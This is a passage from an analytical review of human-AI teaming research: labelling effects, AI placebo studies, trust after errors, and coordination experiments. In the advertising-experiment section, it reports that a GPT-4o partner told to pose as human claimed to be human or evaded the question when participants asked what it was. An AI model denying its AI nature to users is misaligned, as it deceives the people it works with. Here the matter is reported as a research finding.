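The teammate's skill affected how well the pair performed, but its label had no significant effect. This may seem odd, because the label did change how often people accepted its decisions. Simple arithmetic makes it less surprising. Let *p* be the person's accuracy, *q* the teammate's, and *a* the share of decisions on which she goes along with it. If she is no more likely to accept a good decision than a bad one, then

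joint accuracy = *p* + *a* × (*q* − *p*).

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, her teammate is right 80% of the time, and labelling the teammate as an AI raises the share of its suggestions she accepts from 50% to 60%. Joint accuracy rises from 75% to 76%. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the same change in acceptance lowers joint accuracy from 65% to 64%. An experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of teammate would find no average effect of the label on joint accuracy. The label could matter more if it changed which suggestions people accepted, for instance by making them check the worst ones more carefully.

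Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious about disguising an AI as a human. In these studies, the disguise made people accept fewer of the AI's decisions and did not improve performance. Participants also felt more pressed for time when they believed their teammate was human. There are ethical objections to such a disguise as well.

### From advice to shared work

In most of these experiments, nothing happens until the participant decides whether to take the advice. When a teammate acts on its own, its decisions take effect unless she intervenes. In the flood task, the partner's boats leave whether or not she approves, so she relies on it by doing nothing and has to make an effort to stop it. The reliance rule still determines when she should step in, but habit and inattention now make her more likely to rely on the partner.

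Dzindolet and colleagues have some indirect evidence that it matters whether people see a program's verdict before or after they answer. In the experiments where most students refused to rely on the contrast detector, they had committed to an answer before seeing its verdict. In another experiment, where the verdict came first, students made the wrong choice in 27% of cases where the program was wrong and 13% of cases where it was right, so they were more prone to follow its mistakes than to reject its good answers. This held whether the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The comparison is loose, because this experiment measured errors on each slide and the others measured a single choice about coupons.

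People may also apply the reliance rule when they first divide up the work and then not reconsider the division. Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had participants run a simulated orange juice plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. Their use of the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves, as the rule predicts. But once they had assigned a subsystem, they rarely reassigned it within a session, even after it failed.

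*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied both kinds of reliance in trivia tournaments. On some questions the AI could answer for its team unless the humans had muted it. On others it suggested an answer, which the team could adopt or reject. Depending on the theme of the round, teams muted the AI between 30% and 100% of the time and adopted between 28% and 86% of its suggestions. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help and over-relied on it in 1.7% of cases, with confirmation bias among the main causes. So these players did intervene when a teammate could act on its own. Muting is easy and obvious, though, and a flood-task participant who had to watch every boat might intervene much less.

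The tournaments had no partner presented as human to compare with the AI, so they can't show whether the label matters. In the shared writing task in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, participants with an AI partner kept almost the same share of its text, about three quarters, whether or not they believed it was an AI. This gives no sign that thinking of a partner as an AI makes people discard its work, though a belief reported afterwards is weaker evidence than a randomly assigned label.

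## Expectations before the work starts and how experience revises them

A participant in the flood task has some idea of her partner's ability before it sends any boats, based partly on its label and partly on whatever else the experimenter tells her. Once the work starts, she revises that idea according to what she sees. The further the results fall short of what she expected, the more her opinion of the partner drops, so it can drop mainly because she expected a lot.

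### What a description can change

Khadpe et al. (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 140 people plan a trip from Montreal with a travel chatbot secretly operated by a human. Some participants read that the bot resembled a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Others read that it resembled a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a fifth group read no comparison. Before the chat, everyone rated on a five-point scale how usable they expected the bot to be.

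Expectations averaged 3.10 with the two competent comparisons and 2.41 with the two incompetent ones, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. People who read no comparison averaged 2.99, so the incompetent comparisons lowered expectations much more than the competent ones raised them. Khadpe et al. conclude that people expect a lot of chatbots by default, although 2.99 is only the middle of the scale. Expectations also varied most in the group without a comparison, probably because people who hear only "AI" have to imagine the rest.

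Some companies now introduce AI systems as "teammates", a word that implies little about skill but may suggest that the AI has a mind. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a paper in *Human Factors*, tested this in three studies. It divides perceived mind into agency and the capacity to feel, or conscious experience. The first study surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who thought of their AI as a teammate also saw more of both qualities in it, though a survey can't show which belief came first.

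In the second study, 485 students imagined either a human or an AI newcomer joining their team, described as a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI 4.52 for agency and the human 5.87. The gap was much wider for conscious experience, where the AI scored 2.65 and the human 5.91. The AI's agency score was 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label made no difference for the human newcomer.

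In the third study, 505 students imagined an AI that was called either a "teammate" or a "tool". Those who read "teammate" attributed more agency and conscious experience to the AI. Students who saw more agency in the AI also expected it to be more useful and easier to interact with, and were keener to interact with it. But among students who saw equal amounts of mind in the AI, those who had read "teammate" gave lower ratings on all three. For usefulness, the word raised ratings by 0.10 points through perceived agency and lowered them by 0.27 points directly. These opposing effects partly cancelled out, so two of the three ratings had no significant simple correlation with the word.

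The loss may be smaller than estimated. The researchers assigned the words at random, but they couldn't assign how much mind each student saw in the AI. A student who likes AI will probably rate both its mind and its usefulness highly. The statistical model would then overestimate how much perceived agency adds to usefulness, and make the direct effect of "teammate" look too negative. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the students in each experiment, mostly for inattentive answers. People who barely notice a description are unlikely to respond to it, so the word probably matters less outside the laboratory.

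In another scenario study, presenting the AI as a teammate hardly changed how readers saw it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, recruited 484 people and kept 217 after exclusions, about 150 of whom read about a working day with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), readers placed the "teammate" at 31 and the "tool" at 28. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.47 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed an effect like the one in *What's in a Name?*.

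Readers' own views of the AI did predict their answers. Those who saw it more as a teammate also reported much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together as a unit (r = 0.80). Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that a teammate-like AI makes cohesion easier, but the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. One statement about the AI's role was "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one about cohesion was "I have a good relationship with the AI". People would probably answer these similarly.

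### Believing that an AI is helping

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that may still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Several researchers have looked for the same effect by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. These experiments show how much people expect of AI and whether the expectation alone improves their work. They compare supposed AI help with no help, so they don't measure the effect of labeling a partner as AI rather than human.

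Kosch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble words online. In the second of two experiments, 75 people solved 40 puzzles without help and 40 while an AI supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. Nothing actually adjusted the difficulty. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, used a faster task in which a letter flashed for a twentieth of a second and participants chose which of two letters it had been. Half the time, they believed an AI was setting the pace according to the sweat on their skin.

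| Task | Expected with "AI" | Expected without | Actual with "AI" | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles solved | 61% | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Letters identified | 71% | 65% | 90% | 89% |

(The expectations for the letters average people's estimates from before and after the task.)

In both experiments people expected to do better with the AI than without it. They did not overestimate how well they would do with it, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. They expected to solve 61% of the puzzles with the AI and 53% without it, and they solved 61% either way.

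Telling people that an AI performs badly may not stop them from expecting it to help. Kloft and colleagues told half of their 64 participants that an AI system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users, and told the other half that it was unreliable and risky and had worsened performance and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Participants without this check expected to get about 20 more letters out of 200 right with the AI. Those with the check expected only about three more, but still thought they would be faster. Careless reading therefore explained some of the optimism about AI, but not all of it.

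Kloft and colleagues also found a small improvement in actual performance. With the supposed AI, people answered in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and were right slightly more often. Practice made a much bigger difference, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves. Belief in the AI probably did not cause the improvement, because it was no smaller among people who said afterwards that they hadn't believed in the AI.

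A later experiment found no benefit from the AI label. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students the same ordinary computer mouse three times, describing it once as a plain mouse, once as having predictive AI, and once as having AI that used signals from the body. On a seven-point scale of expected performance, students gave the plain mouse 3.6 and the two "AI" mice about 5.6. Their speed, accuracy and workload did not differ significantly between the three. In interviews, several still called the predictive mouse "smoother" or "faster", and nobody suspected a deception.

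Workload did not differ significantly in the experiments by Kosch or Kloft and their colleagues either. Expectations reliably rise when people believe an AI is helping, but the belief does little for the work itself. Von Felten and colleagues also cite research by Langer and colleagues in which people judged the same system more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer". Whether the word "AI" raises or lowers perceived competence therefore depends on what it replaces, which is consistent with the finding that people rate AI below equally good humans.

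People may respond in two ways when a system fails to live up to its description. According to assimilation theory, they see what they expected to see, so a flattering description makes them rate the system higher. According to contrast theory, they judge the system against what they expected, so the same description makes a mediocre system look worse. Kosch and colleagues found some assimilation. People rated their own performance lower after the puzzles than before, but still thought they had done better with the "AI". Kosch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which players first saw other people's ratings of a game. High ratings made players like a good game more and a bad one less.

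### Whether people are harsher on machines

The perfect automation schema is the belief that machines are nearly free of error. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* that this belief may lead people to trust automation more at first and then to forgive it less when it fails. However, people may expect more of a machine without being less forgiving, and a steep loss of trust after a mistake does not prove that they forgive it less.

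Suppose the participant in the flood task expects an AI partner to choose well 90% of the time and a human partner 60% of the time. She is about as sure of both figures as if she had already watched each partner make ten choices, with nine good ones from the AI and six from the human. Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then tells her to add what she sees to these imagined choices. (This simple version holds if her uncertainty takes a form that statisticians call a beta distribution.)

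estimate = (imagined good choices + observed good choices) ÷ (all imagined and observed choices)

Both partners now make two good choices and two bad ones.

| Partner | Estimate before | Estimate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 11 ÷ 14 = 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Human | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 | 0.03 |

Her estimate of the AI falls four times as far as her estimate of the human, although she has treated both partners alike. Each fall equals the share of the evidence that is new (4 ÷ 14) multiplied by the difference between the expected and observed success rates, which is 0.4 for the AI and 0.1 for the human.

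The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers expected a machine to succeed about 93% of the time and a person about 77%. If both had been right only 70% of the time, the machine would have fallen short of expectations by 23 percentage points and the person by seven.

Now suppose she is harsher on the AI and counts each of its failures twice. Her estimate drops to 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. A researcher who measured only how far trust fell couldn't tell whether she was harsher on the AI or had started with a higher expectation of it. To separate the two, the researcher could show participants equally good track records for both partners, check that they expect the same of each, and then have both partners make the same mistakes. If trust in the AI still fell further, harshness would be a possible explanation.

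People might lower their opinion of an AI more after it fails because they judge it harshly, or because they are less sure what to expect from it. Uncertain people change their minds more after any evidence. They should therefore also be quicker to raise their opinion of an AI that does unexpectedly well, whereas harsh participants would overreact only to its failures.

A long record gives a clearer test of whether people judge an AI's failures too harshly. After 20 good choices and 20 bad ones, an even-handed participant who started at 0.90 would estimate the AI's success rate at 29 ÷ 50, or 0.58. If she counted each failure twice, her estimate would be 29 ÷ 70, or 0.41, which is below the actual rate of 0.50. Averaging a high expectation with a 50% record cannot give less than 50%, so an estimate this low would be good evidence of harshness. Algorithm aversion may reflect similar harshness,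 because some people gave up an algorithm for a human forecaster who did worse, but their choice may have depended on more than their estimates of accuracy.

Even if participants really do judge an AI more harshly than a person for the same mistake, this could be reasonable. An AI that sends a boat down a blocked street may repeat the mistake on every similar street until someone changes the program, whereas a person may just have been distracted. One failure can therefore be better evidence of the AI's future choices than of the person's, and a participant who knows this is right to give the AI's failure more weight.

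### When a human or a robot lets someone down

Alarcon and colleagues had 44 people play an investment game with either a human or a small humanoid robot. In each of five rounds, the participant lent the partner between $1 and $13. The partner then ran through a virtual maze to collect boxes worth money and decided how much to pay back. All the partner's actions were recordings, so the human and the robot behaved identically in the maze.

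In the third and fourth rounds the partner let the participant down in one of three ways, matching the three judgements in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. Some partners ran into buildings and searched empty areas, which showed poor ability. Others ran well but paid back less than they had promised, which showed poor integrity. The rest mainly collected red boxes, whose earnings they alone could keep, which showed little benevolence. Participants got the same amount of money back in all three cases.

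Participants did not rate the robot's ability higher than the human's at first, although the perfect automation schema predicts that they would. Ratings of both partners fell after the violations, and the fall did not differ significantly between human and robot, whichever violation participants saw. The schema predicts a larger fall for the robot. Participants also lent less money as the game went on, and they cut their loans to the human more than their loans to the robot.

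The robot did not start with a higher rating than the human, so a steeper fall in its rating would have suggested that participants judged it more harshly. But the experiment was too small to rule out a steeper fall, with only about seven people for each combination of partner and violation, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered. The partners also differed in more than identity, because the robot sat near the participant, moving and talking, while the human went to another room after a brief introduction. Participants may also have wondered why a robot would want money.

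Selfishly collecting red boxes showed no sign of damaging trust in the human more than trust in the robot, as it should have if an AI keeps people's trust because nobody suspects it of selfish motives. Breaking a promise did seem to hurt the human's integrity rating more, while poor running seemed to hurt the robot's more. This pattern was not statistically significant, and with so few people it may well be chance.

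Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how trust changed after a partner made a mistake and apologised. Forty participants built figures from blocks by following spoken instructions, half of them from a human and half from a robot with an expressive face. The first round went well. In the second, the partner gave a wrong instruction and later admitted that the error was its own. Before the third round, it apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to be more careful. It then made no more mistakes. Participants rated the partner after each round.

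| Rating | Partner | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the apology and round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend on the partner | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to depend on the partner | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

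Participants rated the robot about as competent as the human throughout, and their ratings of both fell by nearly two points after the mistake. Even-handed updating predicts this result for two partners who start with equal ratings and make the same mistake. Neither Guo's experiment nor that of Alarcon and colleagues tested the whole schema, because participants in neither experiment started out thinking the machine was more competent than the human.

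Overall trust fell by 1.3 points for the human and only 0.3 for the robot, the reverse of what Guo had predicted. The robot lost less trust because its benevolence rating, shown in the table, rose by more than a point after the mistake. This may be because participants had not expected a machine to take the blame. One wrote that the robot "wanted to shoulder the blame", but doubted that it had understood its error. The robot's competence rating fell as much as the human's, which an average of all three ratings does not show.

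Participants were initially more willing to depend on the human than on the robot. Their willingness then fell further for the human, leaving the two partners level, as in the invented example with the roles reversed. After both partners had apologised and given correct instructions, participants were again more willing to depend on the human, by 0.78 points. Simple updating can't explain this new gap, because two partners with equal ratings should stay equal after equally good work. Participants may have believed a person's promise to be more careful more readily than a robot's, or returned to their original preference once the mistake was behind them.

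Guo recruited most participants through friends, and the human partners were friends of the researcher or the researcher's sister. Assignment to the two partners depended partly on scheduling, so it was not fully random. Participants rated the two partners as equally competent, but with 20 people per partner, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The 95% interval for the gap after the mistake runs from −0.47 to +0.60 points.

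Ratings of language models as advisers fit the same account. At the end of one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 264 participants rated an adviser that was either a human or a language model. When the advice was consistently helpful, people rated the model as more reliable than the human (5.4 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). When the advice was mixed, the model's lead almost disappeared (4.0 against 3.8), even though participants thought both advisers were wrong equally often, but the model was still not rated below the human. A higher initial opinion of the model would be enough to explain this. The evidence is indirect, because different people rated the helpful and the mixed advisers, and the humans and the model wrote their own arguments.

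### Whether trust in AI teammates tends to decline

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) write in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, that trust in AI tends to decline over time because people overestimate its abilities at first, while trust in all-human teams tends to grow. They also report that teams generally trust a new human member more than a new AI. People can overestimate a new AI and still trust it less than a new human. For example, a participant might expect 80% from an AI that manages 60%, and 90% from a human who manages 90%.

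A falling trust score alone, however, does not show that people overestimated an AI teammate. In the first of Kosch and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings of their own performance fell from 4.12 before the puzzles to 2.93 afterwards. The ratings fell about as much among people who knew they had no assistance as among those who believed they had it. If the researchers had tested only the supposed AI, they might have concluded that it had disappointed people, when people had mostly found the puzzles harder than they expected. To show overestimation, a study has to measure what people expected of the AI, compare this with what it achieved, and have some people do the same task with another partner.

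Trust does not always decline. Overall trust in Guo's robot was higher at the end than after the first round. In Qin and colleagues' virtual spacecraft task, ratings of the supposed AI rose over three sessions. Schmutz and colleagues themselves mention an exception in chess, where everyone knows how well computers play. High expectations do no harm if the AI meets them, and trust can rise if it exceeds low ones. If the participant in the flood task expects 60% from an AI, as firmly as before, and then sees it make nine good choices out of ten, her estimate rises to (6 + 9) ÷ 20, or 75%.

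Average trust could also decline when people's initial estimates of the AI are right on average, through the loop between trust and reliance that Lee and See describe. Suppose the AI chooses well 80% of the time, and half of the participants expect 100% while the other half expect 60%. The optimists hand over their districts, see some failures and lower their estimate to 80%. The pessimists keep their districts, see very little of the AI's work and stay at 60%. The average estimate falls from 80% to 70%. An experimenter could check for this by having everyone watch the AI run a district before deciding whether to hand one over.

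## Communication, division of work and team performance

Believing that a teammate is an AI can make people coordinate worse with it, mainly in fast or silent tasks where each has to predict what the other will do next. On many other tasks, researchers have found no drop in performance, and people may even do better by treating a capable AI partner differently from a person. Premise 4, that lower reliance harms the team, therefore holds only for some teams.

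### How a belief affects the team's result

In the flood task, a participant's beliefs about her partner can change the score by affecting what she tells the partner, what she hands over, how much of its work she checks or repeats, and whether she expects it to adapt to her.

Needless checking can reduce a team's good choices only slightly. Suppose a player and her partner can each send 40 boats in ten minutes. She chooses well 70% of the time and her partner 80%, so together they make 60 good choices. Checking one of her partner's choices takes her a quarter as long as sending a boat. If she checks all 40, she sends ten fewer boats and loses seven good choices. She also catches her partner's eight bad choices and replaces them with her own, of which 5.6 are good on average. The team then makes 58.6 good choices instead of 60.

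In this example, checking helps the team only if the partner is wrong more than 25% of the time. If the label "AI" makes her think the partner is wrong 35% of the time instead of 20%, she will check everything, and the team will lose about 2% of its good choices. If she also replaces a quarter of the partner's 32 good choices with her own, the team will lose another 2.4 good choices.

Wrong expectations about whether the partner will adapt can do more damage. Suppose two stranded families are halfway between a person's boats and her partner's. If she expects the partner to respond to her moves, she sends a boat to one family at once and leaves the other to the partner. If she doesn't, she waits to see where its boat goes, which delays both rescues. Because she hasn't moved, the partner has nothing to respond to and looks as unresponsive as she expected.

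### Human teammates described as AI

In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Geoff Musick and colleagues had 46 teams of three escape from imaginary islands in as few moves as possible. Each map had six items to collect. Three were on terrain that only one particular player could cross, and the other three were each halfway between two players, so one of them had to let the other take it. Players took turns and could skip a turn without penalty, but they couldn't talk or write to each other.

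In 15 teams, everyone knew that all the players were human. In another 15, two participants believed that the third player was an AI, though it was a trained human imitating an ordinary player. In the other 16, participants believed that both of their teammates were AIs.

In interviews afterwards, players in the openly human teams described learning to signal by skipping a turn to leave an item to someone else, or by moving early in one direction to claim it. Players who thought their two teammates were AIs rarely did this and mostly reacted to others' moves. They complained that they couldn't communicate, although they had the same signals available.

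Teams with two known humans and one supposed AI were more like the openly human teams. Members of 11 of these 15 teams said they had treated the AI like their human teammate. A few people ignored it because they thought it wouldn't understand signals or because they couldn't predict its moves. Interviews are loose evidence, though, and two of the 11 teams also had a member who described leaving the AI out.

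Musick and colleagues argue that only beliefs can explain these differences, because every player was human. But beliefs also changed how the players behaved. If all three members of a team thought signalling was pointless, each really did have unresponsive teammates. One player complained that the supposed AIs weren't adapting, and may have been right. The comparison is cleaner in the teams with one supposed AI, because the person playing it followed set principles. In those teams, the label seems to have done less harm.

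The study did not examine performance, so it can't show whether poorer signalling led to extra moves. Demir, McNeese and Cooke did examine performance in the drone crews described earlier. According to Musick and colleagues, crews who believed their human pilot was synthetic performed worse and planned ahead less than crews who knew the pilot was human.

*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2023) measured performance in the island game. It compared 15 teams whose members knew they were all human with 15 teams in which two people believed that the third player, also a human, was an AI. *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (Shi, 2023) reprints the average number of moves (fewer is better), leaving out those of the supposed AI.

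| Maps | All openly human | One supposed AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 106.3 | 110.9 | +4.4% |
| Medium | 118.8 | 124.4 | +4.7% |
| Hard | 133.0 | 127.8 | −3.9% |
| All | 357.7 | 362.9 | +1.5% |

The AI label seems to have hurt performance on the easy and medium maps and helped on the hard ones, but there are two simpler explanations for the improvement. The maps get harder in a fixed order, so participants had already played ten rounds with the "AI" before they reached the hard ones and may have learned how it moved. The move count also leaves out the supposed AI's moves, so participants who left more items to it would have a lower count even if the whole team made just as many moves.

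The differences may also be less certain than they look. Based on the standard deviations in the table that Shi reprints, the gaps on the three sets of maps are 1.7 to 2.4 standard deviations. That would be an extraordinarily large effect for a label, and it would make more sense if the reported standard deviations were really standard errors, which are much smaller.

People with a supposed AI on their team also felt that the team had less of a shared understanding. Yet the two groups scored almost the same on a test of how similarly teammates thought about the task, 0.52 with the supposed AI and 0.50 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance on the medium maps statistically accounted for much of the difference in how people felt, so teams may have felt they understood each other less because they had just played worse.

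The label had no detectable effect on cooperation in Mutzner and colleagues' common-pot game. Participants gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round, and this response was about equally strong under both labels. They also tended to repeat their own earlier contributions. After the ten rounds, participants separately decided whether to cooperate with one member of the group, and the label had no detectable effect on that decision either.

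This result is weaker evidence about teams than it seems, because the fourth player's behaviour hardly mattered either. In some groups that player gave all 100 tokens every round, in some it matched the group's previous average, and in the rest it gave nothing. The other players' contributions did not differ significantly between these three conditions. If giving everything or nothing has little effect on the other players, a label is unlikely to have much effect.

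### Making advertisements with an unannounced AI

For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another participant or an AI, without telling them which. The experiment took place in October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace where either could edit text and choose or generate pictures. The AI could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ads.

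People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. The AI did 58% of the text work, whereas a human partner in a human pair does 50% on average, by definition. The share of messages about the task was nine percentage points higher in the AI pairs, and the share of social and emotional messages was eleven points lower. These people relied more on an AI than on a human partner, contrary to what the chain of reasoning predicts.

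Whether the AI helped depends on whether output is counted per person or per team. People with an AI partner submitted 5.8 ads on average, 50% more than the 3.9 per person in human pairs. But a human pair submitted 7.6 ads together, so a second human added more to a team's output than the AI did. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how many more ads people produced with the AI than they would have by themselves.

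Independent raters scored the AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The AI pairs' ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where the ads appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks and cost per click.

Some of the extra conversation may be due to the AI's instructions, which were to pose as a human, ask for confirmation before every action, and prompt its partner with a question or suggestion if the partner went quiet. Just answering these questions would have led people to send many more messages, most of them about the task. With different instructions, the AI and its partner might have exchanged far fewer messages.

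### What recognising the AI can and can't explain

After the task, 94.5% of people with an AI partner recognised it as an AI, but only 57.4% of those with a human partner recognised a human. Ju and Aral counted anyone who chose the midpoint of the seven-point scale as believing that their partner was an AI. This raises the first figure and lowers the second, because people who weren't sure count as right if their partner was an AI and wrong if their partner was human.

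In 97 of the 1,258 sessions with an AI partner, the participant asked who or what the partner was, or named a system such as ChatGPT. The AI said it was an AI in 37 of these sessions, claimed to be human in 28 and evaded the question in 32. Of the participants whose partner falsely claimed to be human, 96% still thought afterwards that they had worked with an AI.

People who recognised the AI sent more messages than those who didn't, and more of their messages were about the task. Recognising the AI may not have caused these differences. Ju and Aral assigned partners at random but could not assign recognition, so people who recognised the AI may have differed from the others from the start.

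An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose half of the participants use chatbots every day and send 40 messages each, and the other half rarely use them and send 25. Recognising the AI doesn't change how many messages anyone sends, but 98% of the regular users recognise it and only 90% of the others do. Those who recognise it will then average about 33 messages and those who don't about 27 or 28, a gap that comes entirely from experience with chatbots.

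The cause could also run the other way, since someone who gives an AI many instructions sees more of how it responds and has more chances to recognise it as an AI. The comparison is also imprecise because only 56 people with an AI partner failed to recognise it. Ju and Aral compared them directly with the 954 who recognised it and found no significant difference in delegation (53% against 60%) or in the share of messages about the task (54% against 56%).

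The human pairs are more informative, because about 380 people in them thought their human partner was an AI or weren't sure. Compared with people who recognised their partner as human, the share of their messages that were about the task was only 1.7 percentage points higher, a difference that was not significant. They also sent about five fewer messages, whereas people with a real AI sent about 13 more than people in human pairs. Belief was not random here either, and a quiet partner may have seemed more like a machine. But the pattern suggests most of the change in how people communicated came from what the AI did.

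Ju and Aral propose telling only some participants that their partner is an AI, to measure the effect of knowing this. They also suggest varying the AI's ability, to separate the effect of having an AI partner from the effect of having a capable partner.

### When an AI replaces a teammate

When an AI replaces a human team member, the team also loses someone whose habits the others knew. Suppose an established team scores 100 points in a video game, 90 with a new human in one seat, and 83 with an AI in that seat. Any newcomer would lower the score by about ten points, and only the other seven are due to the newcomer being an AI. Researchers who compared only the unchanged team with the team that had an AI would wrongly attribute all 17 points to the AI.

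In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) randomly assigned automated co-workers to laboratory teams playing a Nintendo Switch game. The automated co-workers played better than people did, but the teams that received them performed worse and had more coordination failures. Performance fell most in the short term and in teams with low or medium skill.

A loss in team performance that is largest at the beginning would be expected after any change of teammate, since the others need time to learn the newcomer's habits, but it could also mean that players were learning to cope with an AI in particular. Separating these two effects requires a comparison with new human teammates. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also randomised the arrival of new human players, which provides that comparison.

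The same abstract reports that automation reduced trust within the team and individual effort. Having a new teammate does not by itself obviously explain why people would try less hard. They may have left more of the work to the program, in which case the team lost performance by relying on it too much. Premise 4 covers only the risk of relying too little.

Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) describes a similar result from the University of Newcastle. Teams played a game like Pong, and the researchers matched the AI player's skill to that of the human players. All-human teams still did better, apparently because people were better at reading and adjusting to their partners.

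Neither result isolates the effect of the label, because the AIs may also have played differently from people. Earlier drone experiments have the same problem. Musick and colleagues point out that in one of them the software could use and understand only a limited range of text, while all-human crews could write whatever they liked. Current language models don't have that limitation, so those losses are weak evidence about teams that use them.

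### Why the average effect is close to zero

Schmutz and colleagues conclude in their review that adding an AI often reduces coordination and communication, and that human-AI teams frequently underperform. Yet Zhou and colleagues found a pooled effect on objective performance of almost exactly zero (g = 0.008). The findings differ partly because the studies Zhou and colleagues pooled matched the performance of the AI and human partners, so the average excludes losses from a worse AI and gains from a better one.

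An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects on different tasks, and the individual experiments suggest that the effect depends on how closely the partners' actions are linked.

Losses appear mainly when partners have to predict each other's moves from moment to moment, as in Pong, the Nintendo game and, to some extent, the drone crews. In these tasks a wrong guess wastes both partners' effort, and they have less time to correct it than pairs who can discuss their work at leisure. In Georganta and Ulfert's experiments with the fitness app, teams could settle each function by text chat. PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* reports that teams with a supposed AI did as well as openly human teams in both experiments. That includes the pairs, in which trust was lower when one partner was a supposed AI. This is direct evidence against premise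 4 for that kind of task, although the task was simple and may not have required much trust.

The number of humans in the team may also matter. In the island game, people signalled least when they thought that both teammates were AIs. Mutzner and colleagues cite a similar finding by Makovi and colleagues (2025), who saw less cooperation when participants believed that all their partners were machines. One other human may be enough to keep people in the habit of cooperating, which would also benefit the AI. But Demir, McNeese and Cooke found a loss even in crews with two openly human members.

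A shared goal may help more reliably. Mead, Walliser and Shaw (2017), in *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance*, varied whether people expected to be judged separately from their partner or together with it. According to Musick and colleagues' summary, people with a supposed AI partner did worse than people with a human partner when they expected to be judged separately, but the difference disappeared when they expected to be judged together. A shared evaluation had a similar effect in the desert-survival experiment by Nass and colleagues.

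The label's effect may also depend on whether the partner is actually a human or an AI. Most of the label studies that found worse coordination used a hidden human, who could read signals and respond to encouragement, so the team lost something when others stopped offering them. Withholding them from an AI that never used them would not matter, so these studies may exaggerate how much the same belief would harm a team with a real AI. In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, where the partner was always a real AI, the label changed how often people accepted its decisions but not how well the pair performed.

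The conversations in the advertising experiment fit this idea. In human pairs, each person submitted about 0.4 more ads when the share of social and emotional messages was ten percentage points higher. In pairs with an AI, the same difference was associated with almost no change, about 0.06 fewer ads. Friendly conversation may help people work together, or people may chat more when the work is going well. Either way, nothing suggests that people produced less because they were less sociable with an AI.

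Ju and Aral's estimates give little support to their further claim that talking about the task made people working with an AI more productive. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of task messages was associated with only about 0.05 more ads per person and text ratings 0.03 points higher on the seven-point scale. Human pairs who talked mostly about the task produced less, and this pattern is clearer.

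An AI can also bring a team information that its human members lack or fail to share. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 teams a problem in which the facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer. Members could find the right answer only by combining facts that each held separately. Teams with a ChatGPT-based AI that had all the facts decided more accurately than human teams. When the AI had only some of the facts, members mistrusted it more and the team did no better than a human team. Mistrust may have kept members from using some of the AI's information, but this AI also had less information to offer, so the experiment can't show how much the mistrust reduced accuracy.

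AI can also help people think beyond their own specialism. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and Ayoubi) reports that without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced proposals.

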